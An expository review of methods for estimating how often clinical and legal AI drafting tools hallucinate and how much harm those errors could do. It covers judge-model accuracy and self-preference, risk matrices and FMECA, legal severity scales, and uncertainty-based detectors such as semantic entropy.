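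Suppose experts find hallucinations in 1.8% of 1,000 sentences. The judge flags 5.0% of the same sentences but only 4.3% of 100,000 others, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than usual. With $\lambda=1$, the basic method, the estimate drops to 1.1%. The refined version sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as stable as possible. For this judge, $\lambda$ is about 0.31 and the estimate is 1.6%.

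The gain is modest when errors are this rare. By the usual variance formulas, adding unlimited labels from this judge under the refined method improves the estimate as much as adding about 37% more expert labels. The basic method and the correction formula both give wider intervals than the expert labels alone.

Such a judge is more useful for choosing what experts read. In the batch of 10,000 sentences, experts could label all 431 flagged sentences and a random 1,000 of the rest, without knowing which were which. If they found no hallucinations in those 1,000, then by the rule of three the whole unflagged group would contain at most about 29. The batch's rate would lie between 1.35% and 1.64%. Labelling the same number of sentences chosen at random from the whole batch would give an interval of roughly 1.0% to 2.3%.

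### How accurate judge models have been

The 90% sensitivity in the example is optimistic. Bedi and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with those of the two clinicians on summaries of doctor-patient conversations. GPT-5 marked only 48% of the sentences that a clinician called hallucinated, with a specificity of about 98%.

Other judges flag too much. Afrasyab's main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labelled 44% of a validation set unsafe, while a majority of the physicians labelled only 6.7% unsafe, so only about 15% of the judge's flags were right. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was much more lenient. A cautious prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points according to the first judge and 13.1 according to the second. A hospital comparing two prompts can therefore trust the direction of such a result more than its size.

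Even when a judge agrees well with a human annotator overall, a large share of its positive verdicts can be wrong. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) compared a judge with a human annotator on whether each of 300 texts gave the patient a particular diagnosis. Agreement was 85%, with a kappa of 0.72, but 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts were wrong. Judges can do very well on narrower tasks, such as finding the diagnoses in a text, which is much easier than deciding whether a transcript supports an inference. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges that extracted diagnoses or checked whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion reached at least 95% precision and 96% recall.

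The measured error rate also depends on the instructions given to the judge. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that a judge told to treat every unanchored claim as a hallucination will flag legitimate medical inference and inflate the rate. That objection is fair if the clinic's definition allows inference, but under Asgari and colleagues' stricter definition those flags are correct. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that changing the standard moved the share of real vendor notes with a reportable fault from 27.8% to 96.5%. It also found that a judge's performance on planted errors did not carry over to real notes, so a team should measure its judge's sensitivity and specificity on its own drafts.

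A hospital should measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again when the drafting model changes. Lee and colleagues point out that their correction still works if the proportion of errors shifts, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. But their correction requires the judge to make mistakes at the same rates on the new model's text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption with two models' answers to biology exam questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on the first model's answers and 1.38 on the second's, where guessing would give 1. Using one model's labels to correct both scores made the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. A hospital that corrected a new model's score with labels from the old one could make the same mistake.

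### Judges and their own model family

A judge that is lenient toward text from its own developer's models will make that developer's drafting tool look safer than it is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then each ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. Better writing cannot explain this gap, because the rankings being compared are of the same answer. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing which model wrote each answer made the effect slightly smaller, so the models were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning.

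On average, models ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than models from other families did. This average includes each model's rankings of its own answers, so it doesn't separate a preference for related models from a preference for its own output. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgments.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that judges were modestly more lenient toward their own family after accounting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's answers were. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which used human labels as the reference, found a preference for related models in most of the pairs it tested. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect for any of three answer-writing models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8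 of 20 judges favored their own output and 9 marked it down. Most of these studies had judges rank or rate whole answers, which depends more on taste than checking one sentence against a transcript does.

Choosing a judge from another model family is an easy precaution, but it doesn't replace expert labels for each tool under comparison. Related models can miss the same hallucinations. GPT-5 missed 19 hallucinations in Bedi and colleagues' conversation summaries, and the smaller GPT-5-mini, which scored the same sentences, gave 7 of them its highest score for support. Agreement between two related models is therefore weak evidence that a sentence is grounded.

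### Why test results may not hold in use

Many test sets contain trick questions, such as those with a false premise. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of orthodontic advice by Allaf and Ozcan (2026), models made clinically consequential errors in 26.7% of answers to false-premise questions and 1.8% of answers to the rest. At those rates, the overall error rate would be 14% on a test where half the questions have a false premise, but 2.3% in a clinic where one in fifty does. Trick questions are useful for finding weaknesses, but evaluators should report error rates for them separately from those for ordinary questions.

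Prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Afrasyab gave four models the same section headings and changed only the instructions. The judge marked 23% of answers unsafe when the instructions were to avoid definite conclusions without enough information, and 80% when they were to commit to an answer. So a vendor's published rate may not apply once a hospital rewrites the note template.

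Most tests also run each case once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions, in 136 groups of four close variants, and ran every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each. The scores differ because one mistake affects many sets of four tries. If a model gets a question right on five of six tries, its single-try score is 83%, but its score for four correct tries is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries contain no mistake.

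On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. A single run can easily miss a case that fails one time in six. Testers of a drafting tool should therefore generate several drafts from each source, including some after small changes to the source, such as reordering the complaints in a transcript. The 85.8% figure doesn't apply to drafting, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that some model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading images.

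A closed product can change between the test and the day a doctor uses it. Kelly and colleagues excluded Gemini 3.5 Flash from their results because Google had retired it and was redirecting its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. In law, LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* notes that today's research tools are much better than those Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024, and that it is a mistake to cite the old rates against the current tools. LexisNexis has changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a blog post about its citations. A buyer should record the product version and date for every test, and label a small new sample at regular intervals even if the vendor has announced no change.

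Published studies often don't report a hallucination rate that could serve as a starting estimate. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of language models for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment. Only two counted hallucinations, and none tested a model prospectively in clinical use.

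## Weighting errors by the harm they could do

To weight a drafting tool's errors by harm, several published methods borrow from the safety rules for medical devices and health software.

### The risk matrix

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. DCB0129, an NHS standard, covers clinical risk in the manufacture of health IT systems. Safety reports for NHS record standards also draw on its guidance, as the *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report* explains. The safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* contains this matrix:

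| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 90%) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (60–90%) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (10–60%) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (1–10%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (under 1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The percentages come from Asgari and colleagues, who use the same likelihood and consequence categories in almost the same words. A risk that scores 4 or 5 is unacceptable and must be reduced. A score of 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical, and a score of 2 only if reducing it further would cost more than it is worth. A score of 1 needs no action.

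For a single patient, "minor" means a negligible or brief minor injury, "significant" means a lasting minor injury, "considerable" means a severe injury with quick recovery, and "major" means death or a lasting severe injury. The same harm moves up one class if it affects several patients, so "catastrophic" covers several deaths. The number of patients matters for software because a prompt that makes a model leave out allergies can affect hundreds of them before anyone notices, while a doctor's mistake usually affects one.

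The likelihood and consequence in the matrix should describe the same event. For example, because the knee-pain note omits the ulcer, the next doctor might prescribe more ibuprofen, and the ulcer might bleed and kill the patient, which is a "major" consequence. If 20% of notes omit something this important, and one such omission in 1,000 leads to a death, the likelihood of death is 0.02% per note. That is "very low", and combined with a major consequence it scores 2. Using the 20% omission rate as the likelihood would raise the score to 3. Asgari and colleagues base likelihood on how often the error occurs, so their method leans toward caution.

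A hospital can't learn from error counts alone how often errors lead to harm, but it can ask physicians for an estimate. For *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), researchers used 71 pairs of summaries in which physicians had judged one summary more complete or correct. They asked physicians to imagine a clinic using the worse one. The physicians rated how bad the resulting harm could be (none; mild or moderate; severe or death) and, separately, how likely it was.

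### How the unit changes the score

The hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences falls in the "low" band. At that rate, roughly 35% of notes would contain a hallucination, which falls in the "medium" band. The table below adds the same calculation for major hallucinations, of which there were 84 in 12,999 sentences. The calculation assumes 29 sentences per note and independent errors. The scores assume that the outcome is death or lasting severe injury to one patient.

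| Unit | At least one hallucination | At least one major hallucination | Score for major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 1.47% (low) | 0.65% (very low) | 2 |
| One note | 35% (medium) | 17% (medium) | 3 |
| Twenty notes | Over 99% (very high) | 98% (very high) | 5 |

The same 84 errors can therefore score 2, 3 or 5. The note is the right unit because Asgari and colleagues set their bands by the number of errors per 25 notes. A vendor that looked up its error rate per sentence in these bands would make its tool seem safer than it is.

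Twenty-five notes are too few to place a tool in a band. Asgari and colleagues found one major hallucination in experiment 8 and two in experiment 11, or 4% and 8% of notes if each was in a different note. Both rates fall in the "low" band, but a third affected note in experiment 11 would have moved its rate to "medium". The 95% Wilson interval for one affected note in 25 runs from 0.7% to 19.5%, which overlaps three bands.

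A hospital could also lower its scores by splitting one hazard into several. If 17% of notes contain a major hallucination, that hazard has a medium likelihood and scores 3 if its consequence is rated "considerable". If it were split into four equally common types, each type would affect under 5% of notes and score 2, although the notes would be no safer. Finalizing the list of hazards before counting errors, and also scoring the combined hazard, prevents this.

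### Adding the chance of catching an error

The matrix has no separate axis for whether someone would catch the error in time. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) adds one. A team lists the ways a process can fail, works out the effect of each failure, and rates each one for severity, occurrence and detectability. A higher detectability rating means that the failure is harder to catch. The usual way to combine the ratings, as in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, is to multiply them into a risk priority number:

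$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

The team then deals with the highest-scoring failures first. The formula resembles the earlier one for a system risk score, but it uses ratings instead of measured frequencies, catch rates and harm weights, and it gives a score for each failure instead of a total.

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted FMECA to clinical summaries written by language models. A panel of eight experts from several disciplines used published studies and brainstorming to list 14 failure modes, and wrote a five-point scale for each of the three ratings. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, then produced 36 discharge summaries from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers annotated the summaries independently in two rounds.

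The reviewers' agreement improved between the rounds, becoming moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on their severity and detectability. They also found the method fairly easy to use, giving it a mean usability score of 79.2 out of 100.

Agreement on severity matters because a harm weight that depends on who assigns it is of little use. But summaries for four patients can't show how often each failure would occur across a hospital. Reviewers can also agree that an error is easy to catch and still miss it in practice. A hospital could test the detectability ratings by planting errors in drafts and counting how many its doctors find.

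### The trouble with multiplying ratings

The standard criticism of FMECA is that its ratings only put things in order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nothing makes it twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings treats them as if they were real quantities. Suppose an invented blood thinner rates 5 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability, and an invented follow-up call rates 2, 5 and 2. Then

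$$5\times2\times2 \;=\; 2\times5\times2 \;=\; 20,$$

so the two errors get the same priority, although one could kill a patient and the other wastes a phone call.

The tie depends on how the team happened to number the severity scale. If the five levels were numbered 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 instead, their order would stay the same, but the blood thinner would score 400 and the phone call 30. Multiplying the ratings also gives many different situations the same score, because three five-point scales allow 125 combinations of ratings but only 30 different products.

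The NHS matrix has a similar weakness, even though it doesn't use multiplication, because swapping the likelihood and consequence ranks never changes the score. For example, a very high likelihood of a lasting minor injury and a low likelihood of several deaths both score 4.

*A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* compares published risk ratings with a radiation oncology clinic's own records. For one failure, an inaccurate outline of the area to be treated or protected, the published ratings on ten-point scales were 5 for detectability, 6 for occurrence and 6.2 for severity, a product of 186. The clinic's records gave 10 for both detectability and occurrence because staff had logged every trivial slip, and most of those slips had a severity of 1 to 3. With a severity of 2, the product is 200, close to the published figure even though the clinic's errors were more frequent and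 much less serious.

*Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* values the number FMECA produces because it lets a team compare risks in an ordinary spreadsheet, which non-technical staff can audit. *Using Failure Mode, Effect and Criticality Analysis to Improve Safety*, on a COVID vaccination campaign, concedes that the ratings are subjective and recommends writing explicit criteria for each one and having the whole team discuss every failure. These are good reasons to do the exercise, but they don't make the product of the ratings meaningful.

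Checking the ratings against recorded data, as the oncology clinic did, is a better reply, but it works only if the records cover errors of the same severity as the one being rated. A hospital that paired the frequency of all hallucinations with the severity of the worst ones would repeat the clinic's mismatch. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tested two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics. They observed the real process, showed the teams' findings to other staff, and compared them with reported incidents. A hospital could test its analysis of a drafting tool in the same ways.

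A hospital that has error counts for two tools can compare them without ratings by calculating how large a harm weight would have to be to change its choice. Experiment 8 produced one major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and experiment 11 produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. If a major hallucination does $w$ times as much harm as a major omission, the totals are $w+10$ and $2w$. Experiment 11 comes out safer if $w$ is below 10, so doctors can disagree about whether $w$ is 2 or 5 and still choose the same prompt.

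Another option is to report the rate at each level of harm separately. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) cites a test in which Chen and colleagues had a model draft replies to 156 simulated patient messages. Of the drafts, 7.1% risked severe harm and 0.6% risked death, mostly because they understated how urgent the situation was. The 0.6% is a single draft, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 3.5%, and a combined score would hide how little evidence there is about the worst outcome.

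### How harm tiers change a comparison of models

In their orthodontic audit, Allaf and Ozcan put 100 questions to five models. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one they classed as clinically consequential. This clinical tier covers invented treatment protocols, outdated clinical claims and wrong numbers. They put invented appliances in an operational tier because these would mainly waste a clinician's time, and untraceable citations and misattributed findings in an epistemic tier because these make an answer harder to check. They found far more consequential errors on false-premise questions than on others.

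| Model | Any hallucination | Excluding citations that could not be checked | Clinical tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

Most of the hallucinations were citation problems. Llama gave 10.8 citations per answer, and 48.9% of them were not in the databases. Claude gave 3.0 per answer, and 15.8% were missing. Another 78 answers counted as hallucinated only because the database request had failed, and these are excluded from the third column.

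The models' rates span 27 percentage points for any hallucination but only six in the clinical tier, where no pair of models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o swap places between the two measures, so the figures support a weaker claim than Allaf and Ozcan's conclusion that the measures rank the models differently. In relative terms, the gap between Llama and Claude is wider in the clinical tier, where Llama's rate is 1.6 times Claude's, compared with 1.4 times for any hallucination.

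With 100 questions, the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a six-point difference, so, as Allaf and Ozcan stress, it doesn't show that the models are equally safe. But it does show that a buyer who compares total hallucination rates may mostly be comparing how the models cite sources.

The size of the clinical tier depends on definitions that Allaf and Ozcan chose themselves, and no clinician outside the team rated the answers. They tried six definitions. The tier held 57 answers when it included only invented protocols, and 218 when it included everything except pure citation errors. Adding invented appliances alone raised the count from 65 to 124 and made the differences between models clearly significant. There is a good case for including them, because choosing a bracket system that doesn't exist over a suitable one is a clinical error.

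Of the 100 questions, 45 mentioned something that doesn't exist, so neither 89.8% nor 13.0% estimates how these models do in everyday use. Under the labelling rules, only answers to those 45 questions could count as invented protocols, so the method itself produced part of the large gap in consequential errors between false-premise questions and the others.

Allaf and Ozcan checked 53 answers that a rule had flagged for unsupported numbers. Nine contained a wrong number, 36 gave acceptable numbers without a source, and they could not settle the other eight. An automatic harm score that treated every flagged answer as a clinical error would have overstated the problem about sixfold.

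### Scoring harm from the wording

Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to estimate potential harm from the words of an answer alone. A program looks for phrases in six categories: treatment instructions, warnings against a treatment, doses, urgency, high-risk drugs and overconfident assertions. The score is

$$\text{RSHS}(x)=\frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{p\in P_k} w_{k,p}\,n(p,x)}{1+\log(1+|x|)}.$$

Here $x$ is the answer and $|x|$ is its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. $P_k$ is the set of phrases in category $k$, $n(p,x)$ records whether phrase $p$ appears, and $w_{k,p}$ is the weight of that phrase. Doshi set the weights by hand. For example, advice not to seek medical care has a higher weight than a general urgency cue. The denominator keeps long answers from scoring high just because they contain more words.

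Suppose "stop" has a weight of 2 and "warfarin", a blood thinner, has a weight of 1. A ten-token answer telling a patient to stop taking warfarin scores $3/(1+\log 11)$, or 0.88 with natural logarithms. An equally long answer telling the patient *not* to stop also contains both words, so it scores at least as high. If the instruction to stop appears in a 100-token answer with no other listed phrases, the score drops to 0.53, even though the patient reads the same dangerous advice.

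Doshi intends the score for comparing models and rules out using it to detect hallucinations or as a threshold for deployment, because it doesn't measure whether the advice is correct. In a clinic note, "amlodipine 5 mg daily" would get the same score whether or not the patient takes the drug. A correct discharge summary with ten doses could score higher than a note with one invented dose, and omitting the ulcer would add nothing.

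Doshi tested the score on 200 synthetic patient questions, mainly with three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of small, older models. The largest gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and urgency cues in 33.5%, compared with 13.5% and 0.5% for the smallest. Doshi also measured how similar each answer was in meaning to the question, and found only a few answers with risky advice that had little to do with what the patient asked. Doshi did not compare the scores with clinicians' ratings, so the study doesn't show that higher scores mean more harm.

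A risk score for drafts could still use word patterns to estimate harm. A verifier would estimate whether a sentence lacks support, and the patterns would help decide which unsupported sentences the doctor sees first. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a safety system for patient chatbots, also rates harm and hallucination risk separately, but it uses a small language model for both. Each rating has five levels, and the harm scale, adapted from ISO 14971, runs from minimal informational risk to life-threatening.

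### Severity in legal drafting

Allaf and Ozcan put untraceable citations in their mildest tier, but in a brief they can lead to sanctions. Legal drafting therefore needs its own severity scale. Researchers have published scales for related tasks, but there appears to be none for errors in briefs or legal memos.

Some of these scales measure how far a statement is from the truth rather than how much harm it could do. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, had lawyers check models' summaries of laws in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. A summary counted as a minor hallucination if it was right in most essential respects, for example if only the subsection number was slightly off, and as a major one if it was worse. Two lawyers' ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.66. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) has a general scale from 0 to 4, with 3.0 for citing the wrong law and 4.0 for inventing a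 statute or case.

In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) had a model rate errors by an Indian consumer-law chatbot from 1 to 5 and discarded those rated below 4. In one conversation, unsupported phone numbers for a consumer commission got a 5. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) measured how often eight systems that answer questions from legal texts hallucinated, and how severe the hallucinations were. The share of responses with hallucinations ranged from under 10% to nearly half. A firm can't simply reuse these ratings, because a lawyer filing a brief has different things at stake from a consumer or an employee asking about data protection.

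For outdated authority, *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) ranks how a later court treated an earlier case, from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for invalidating it. It averages how many steps a model's labels are from the correct ones. Labelling an overruled case "neutral" counts as four steps of error and "criticized" as only one, although a lawyer may rely on the overruled case either way. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error, about 0.39 steps, but failed to recognize 9 of the 30 invalidated cases.

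A scale for briefs and memos would need to cover at least four kinds of error:

| Error | Harm if nobody notices | How a reviewer could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority: the case does not exist | The argument loses its support, and the lawyer risks sanctions | Search a case database |
| Reversed holding: the court decided the opposite | The brief hands the other side a case to use | Read the decision |
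| Missed overruling: the case is no longer good law | The argument rests on a rule that no longer applies | Check how later courts treated the case |
| Wrong pinpoint: the citation leads to the wrong page or subsection | Usually only lost time | Open the cited passage |

*LexAgentHallu* (2026) includes another candidate, mistaking the rank of an authority, such as treating a local regulation as if it overrode a national statute.

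Experts disagree about how to rank these errors. Thomson Reuters (2024), which sells legal research software, considers a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer a low risk because researchers will notice it when they read the cited law. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, argues that a real case cited for something it doesn't support may be worse than an invented one. Much of this disagreement is about detectability. A database search easily exposes an invented case, but a false account of a real case is easy to catch only by reading the case. Rating severity and detectability separately, as in FMECA, would let a firm use its own evidence on how often its lawyers read the cases they cite.

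The type of error also doesn't determine how much harm it does. Under the US Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives a party 30 days to appeal in an ordinary civil case, and Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days if a federal agency is a party. A draft that cites one for the other is off by only one subsection, but a client who lost to an agency 35 days ago might then give up a valid appeal, and a client in a private dispute who was told 60 days could file too late.

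Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, use this rule as their main example and propose weighting each claim by its risk. A claim matters if its truth or falsity could plausibly change someone's legal action, deadline, rights or argument. On high-risk questions, an answer that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for handling uncertainty, however good the rest is. They have tried their labels only on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so the method still needs testing on real drafts.

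Weighting each error by the claim it affects suits legal drafting better than a fixed penalty for each type of error. In the supplier's brief, the argument that the email ended the contract depends on the sentence citing *Harlow*, so misstating that case is a major error. The same mistake in a background paragraph on the history of written notice might have no effect on the argument.

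## Scoring a draft from the model's own uncertainty

Some risk scores estimate which lines of a draft contain an invention, such as a made-up drug in a clinical note, without using any source document. They measure how uncertain the model was when it wrote each line, on the assumption that a model that is making something up could easily have written something else. Harm weights, by contrast, measure how bad the invention would be.

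### Token probabilities, self-assessment and repeated samples

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest score averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens it chose:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i \mid s_{<i},x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s_i$ is the $i$-th token, $s_{<i}$ denotes the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A low average suggests uncertainty, but averaging can hide one doubtful word. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a drug name with a probability of 0.1 and 19 other tokens with a probability of 0.95 each. It gets about the same score as a sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.85. Using the lowest probability instead of the average would expose the drug name, although *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) found that this made a negligible difference on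 clinical exam questions.

Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. The model divides probability between "takes ibuprofen most days" and "uses ibuprofen regularly", even if it would mention ibuprofen every time.

Another option is to ask the model whether its answer is true. A method called P(True) shows the model several of its own answers, then one proposed answer to label "true" or "false". The score is the probability the model assigns to "true".

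A program can also generate several answers to the same prompt and measure how much they differ, as SelfCheckGPT does (*Self-Attention as Transport*, 2026). This method should catch errors like one that Kalai and colleagues report. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the same date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to compare repeated answers by meaning instead of wording. They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

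Their program samples about ten answers to a question. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgment. It then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out they are:

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_{c}P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

$P(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. The full version estimates $P(c)$ by adding up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group and performs about as well.

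One of their examples is the question "What is the target of sotorasib?", a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes gives KRAS G12D. Suppose ten samples fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Samples | $P(c)$ | $-P(c)\ln P(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C (correct) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR, a different protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
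| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different. A program that compared exact wording would also give 2.30 to ten different phrasings of the correct answer.

The score applies to the question, so a draft with "KRAS G12C" gets the same 0.90 as a draft with "EGFR". To score the line in the draft, a developer could use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.6 for "KRAS G12C" and 0.1 for "EGFR".

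The result also depends on how finely the program separates meanings. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into different groups and raised a false alarm. "Ibuprofen" and "ibuprofen 400 mg" pose the same problem in a clinic note, but there the dose may matter.

### Ranking and calibration

Researchers usually judge these scores by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy based on wording, and 0.698 for P(True).

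They withheld the passages that contained the answers, because models that saw them made too few mistakes to study. A model drafting a clinic note, by contrast, has the transcript. One test in *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included the source passages, and the AUROC of semantic entropy in that test was only 0.62 to 0.74.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector gives every hallucinated sentence 0.9 and every supported sentence 0.8. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but a doctor who reads 0.8 as an 80% chance of error will be badly misled. Calibration is the match between scores and actual frequencies: of the sentences that score 0.8, about 80% should be hallucinated. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ answers into bins by score:

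$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed rate}_b-\text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Good calibration isn't enough either. If 1.5% of sentences are hallucinated, a detector that gives every sentence a score of 0.015 is perfectly calibrated and can't tell a doctor where to look.

Testoni and Calixto measured AUROC and calibration error on 1,810 exam questions from eleven health specialties. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, DeepSeek-R1-70B had the best AUROC of ten open models, 0.898, but the worst calibration error, 0.119. Llama-3.1-70B ranked its answers slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.873, but had a third of the calibration error. At a temperature of 0.6, which makes sampling less random, DeepSeek-R1-70B had the best calibration in about half of the specialties. A clinic therefore can't rely on a published calibration figure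 unless it uses the same sampling settings.

A hospital can correct poorly calibrated scores by measuring how often drafts with a given score turn out to be wrong and using that frequency instead. This requires labelled drafts, as does setting a threshold. Semantic entropy always needs this conversion because a score of 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2.30 is not a probability.

### Learning risk from internal signals

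Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as long as writing one. Tong and colleagues' detector, HaluNet, needs only the original answer. For each token, it records the probability of the chosen token, the entropy over all possible next tokens, and the hidden state, a long list of numbers inside the model that represents the text so far. A small neural network turns these into one risk score. Tong and colleagues trained it on answers labelled by a judge model that had access to the reference answers.

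Three people labelled 300 answers, of which 284 were clear enough to use. On those, HaluNet's AUROC was 0.874, compared with 0.757 for semantic entropy and 0.769 for SelfCheckGPT. A plain logistic regression on the same internal signals reached 0.835, so most of the gain came from the signals, not the network. On one of the two models tested, answering and scoring with HaluNet took about an eighth as long as with semantic entropy.

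Of the riskiest fifth of answers, 96.5% were wrong, but so were about 47% of all the answers in this test. If 1.5% of the sentences in a clinic's notes are hallucinated, then even with a perfect ranking, only 7.5% of the riskiest fifth would be hallucinated. Tong and colleagues also say the score is not a calibrated probability. They tested mainly short answers, cut off at 50 tokens, and a detector trained on trivia may do worse on medical notes. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simpler trained detector did worse on questions unlike those it was trained on.

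*Agentic Hallucination Risk Scoring for Medical LLMs* (Kapadia and Masum, 2026) combines five uncertainty signals into a risk score for answers to medical questions. A medical language model writes an answer, and if the signals cross a threshold, the system escalates it to a GPT model rather than a doctor. The GPT model adds clinical knowledge to improve the answer. Tests on three sets of biomedical questions gave "an up to 38% safety increase" at the most sensitive threshold setting.

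The abstract does not define "safety" or specify what the 38% is a percentage of. If 40 of 100 answers are wrong, correcting 38% of those would fix about 15, while raising accuracy by 38 percentage points would fix 38. If escalated answers count as safe, the figure doesn't show that any were fixed. The 38% is also the best result from the setting that escalates most readily, so a hospital shouldn't expect 38% fewer hallucinations.

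Kapadia and Masum also report that entropy was the main signal separating escalated answers from the rest. Since the system uses these signals to choose which answers to escalate, this finding shows which signal most affects that choice, but not how well it detects errors.

### When the model repeats a mistake

If all ten sotorasib answers had been "KRAS G12D", which is wrong, the semantic entropy would have been 0, the same as for a question the model always gets right. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that this happens because entropy measures how much the model's possible answers differ in meaning, not whether they are correct.

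In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each trivia or science question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing. It could hardly do better, because self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy and no correct answer can score lower.

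Token probabilities and P(True) also got worse on self-consistent errors, though by less. Detectors trained on hidden states got worse too, but their AUROC was still 0.75 to 0.86 when they had trained on the same kind of question.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, sampling will miss a larger share of the errors that stronger models make.

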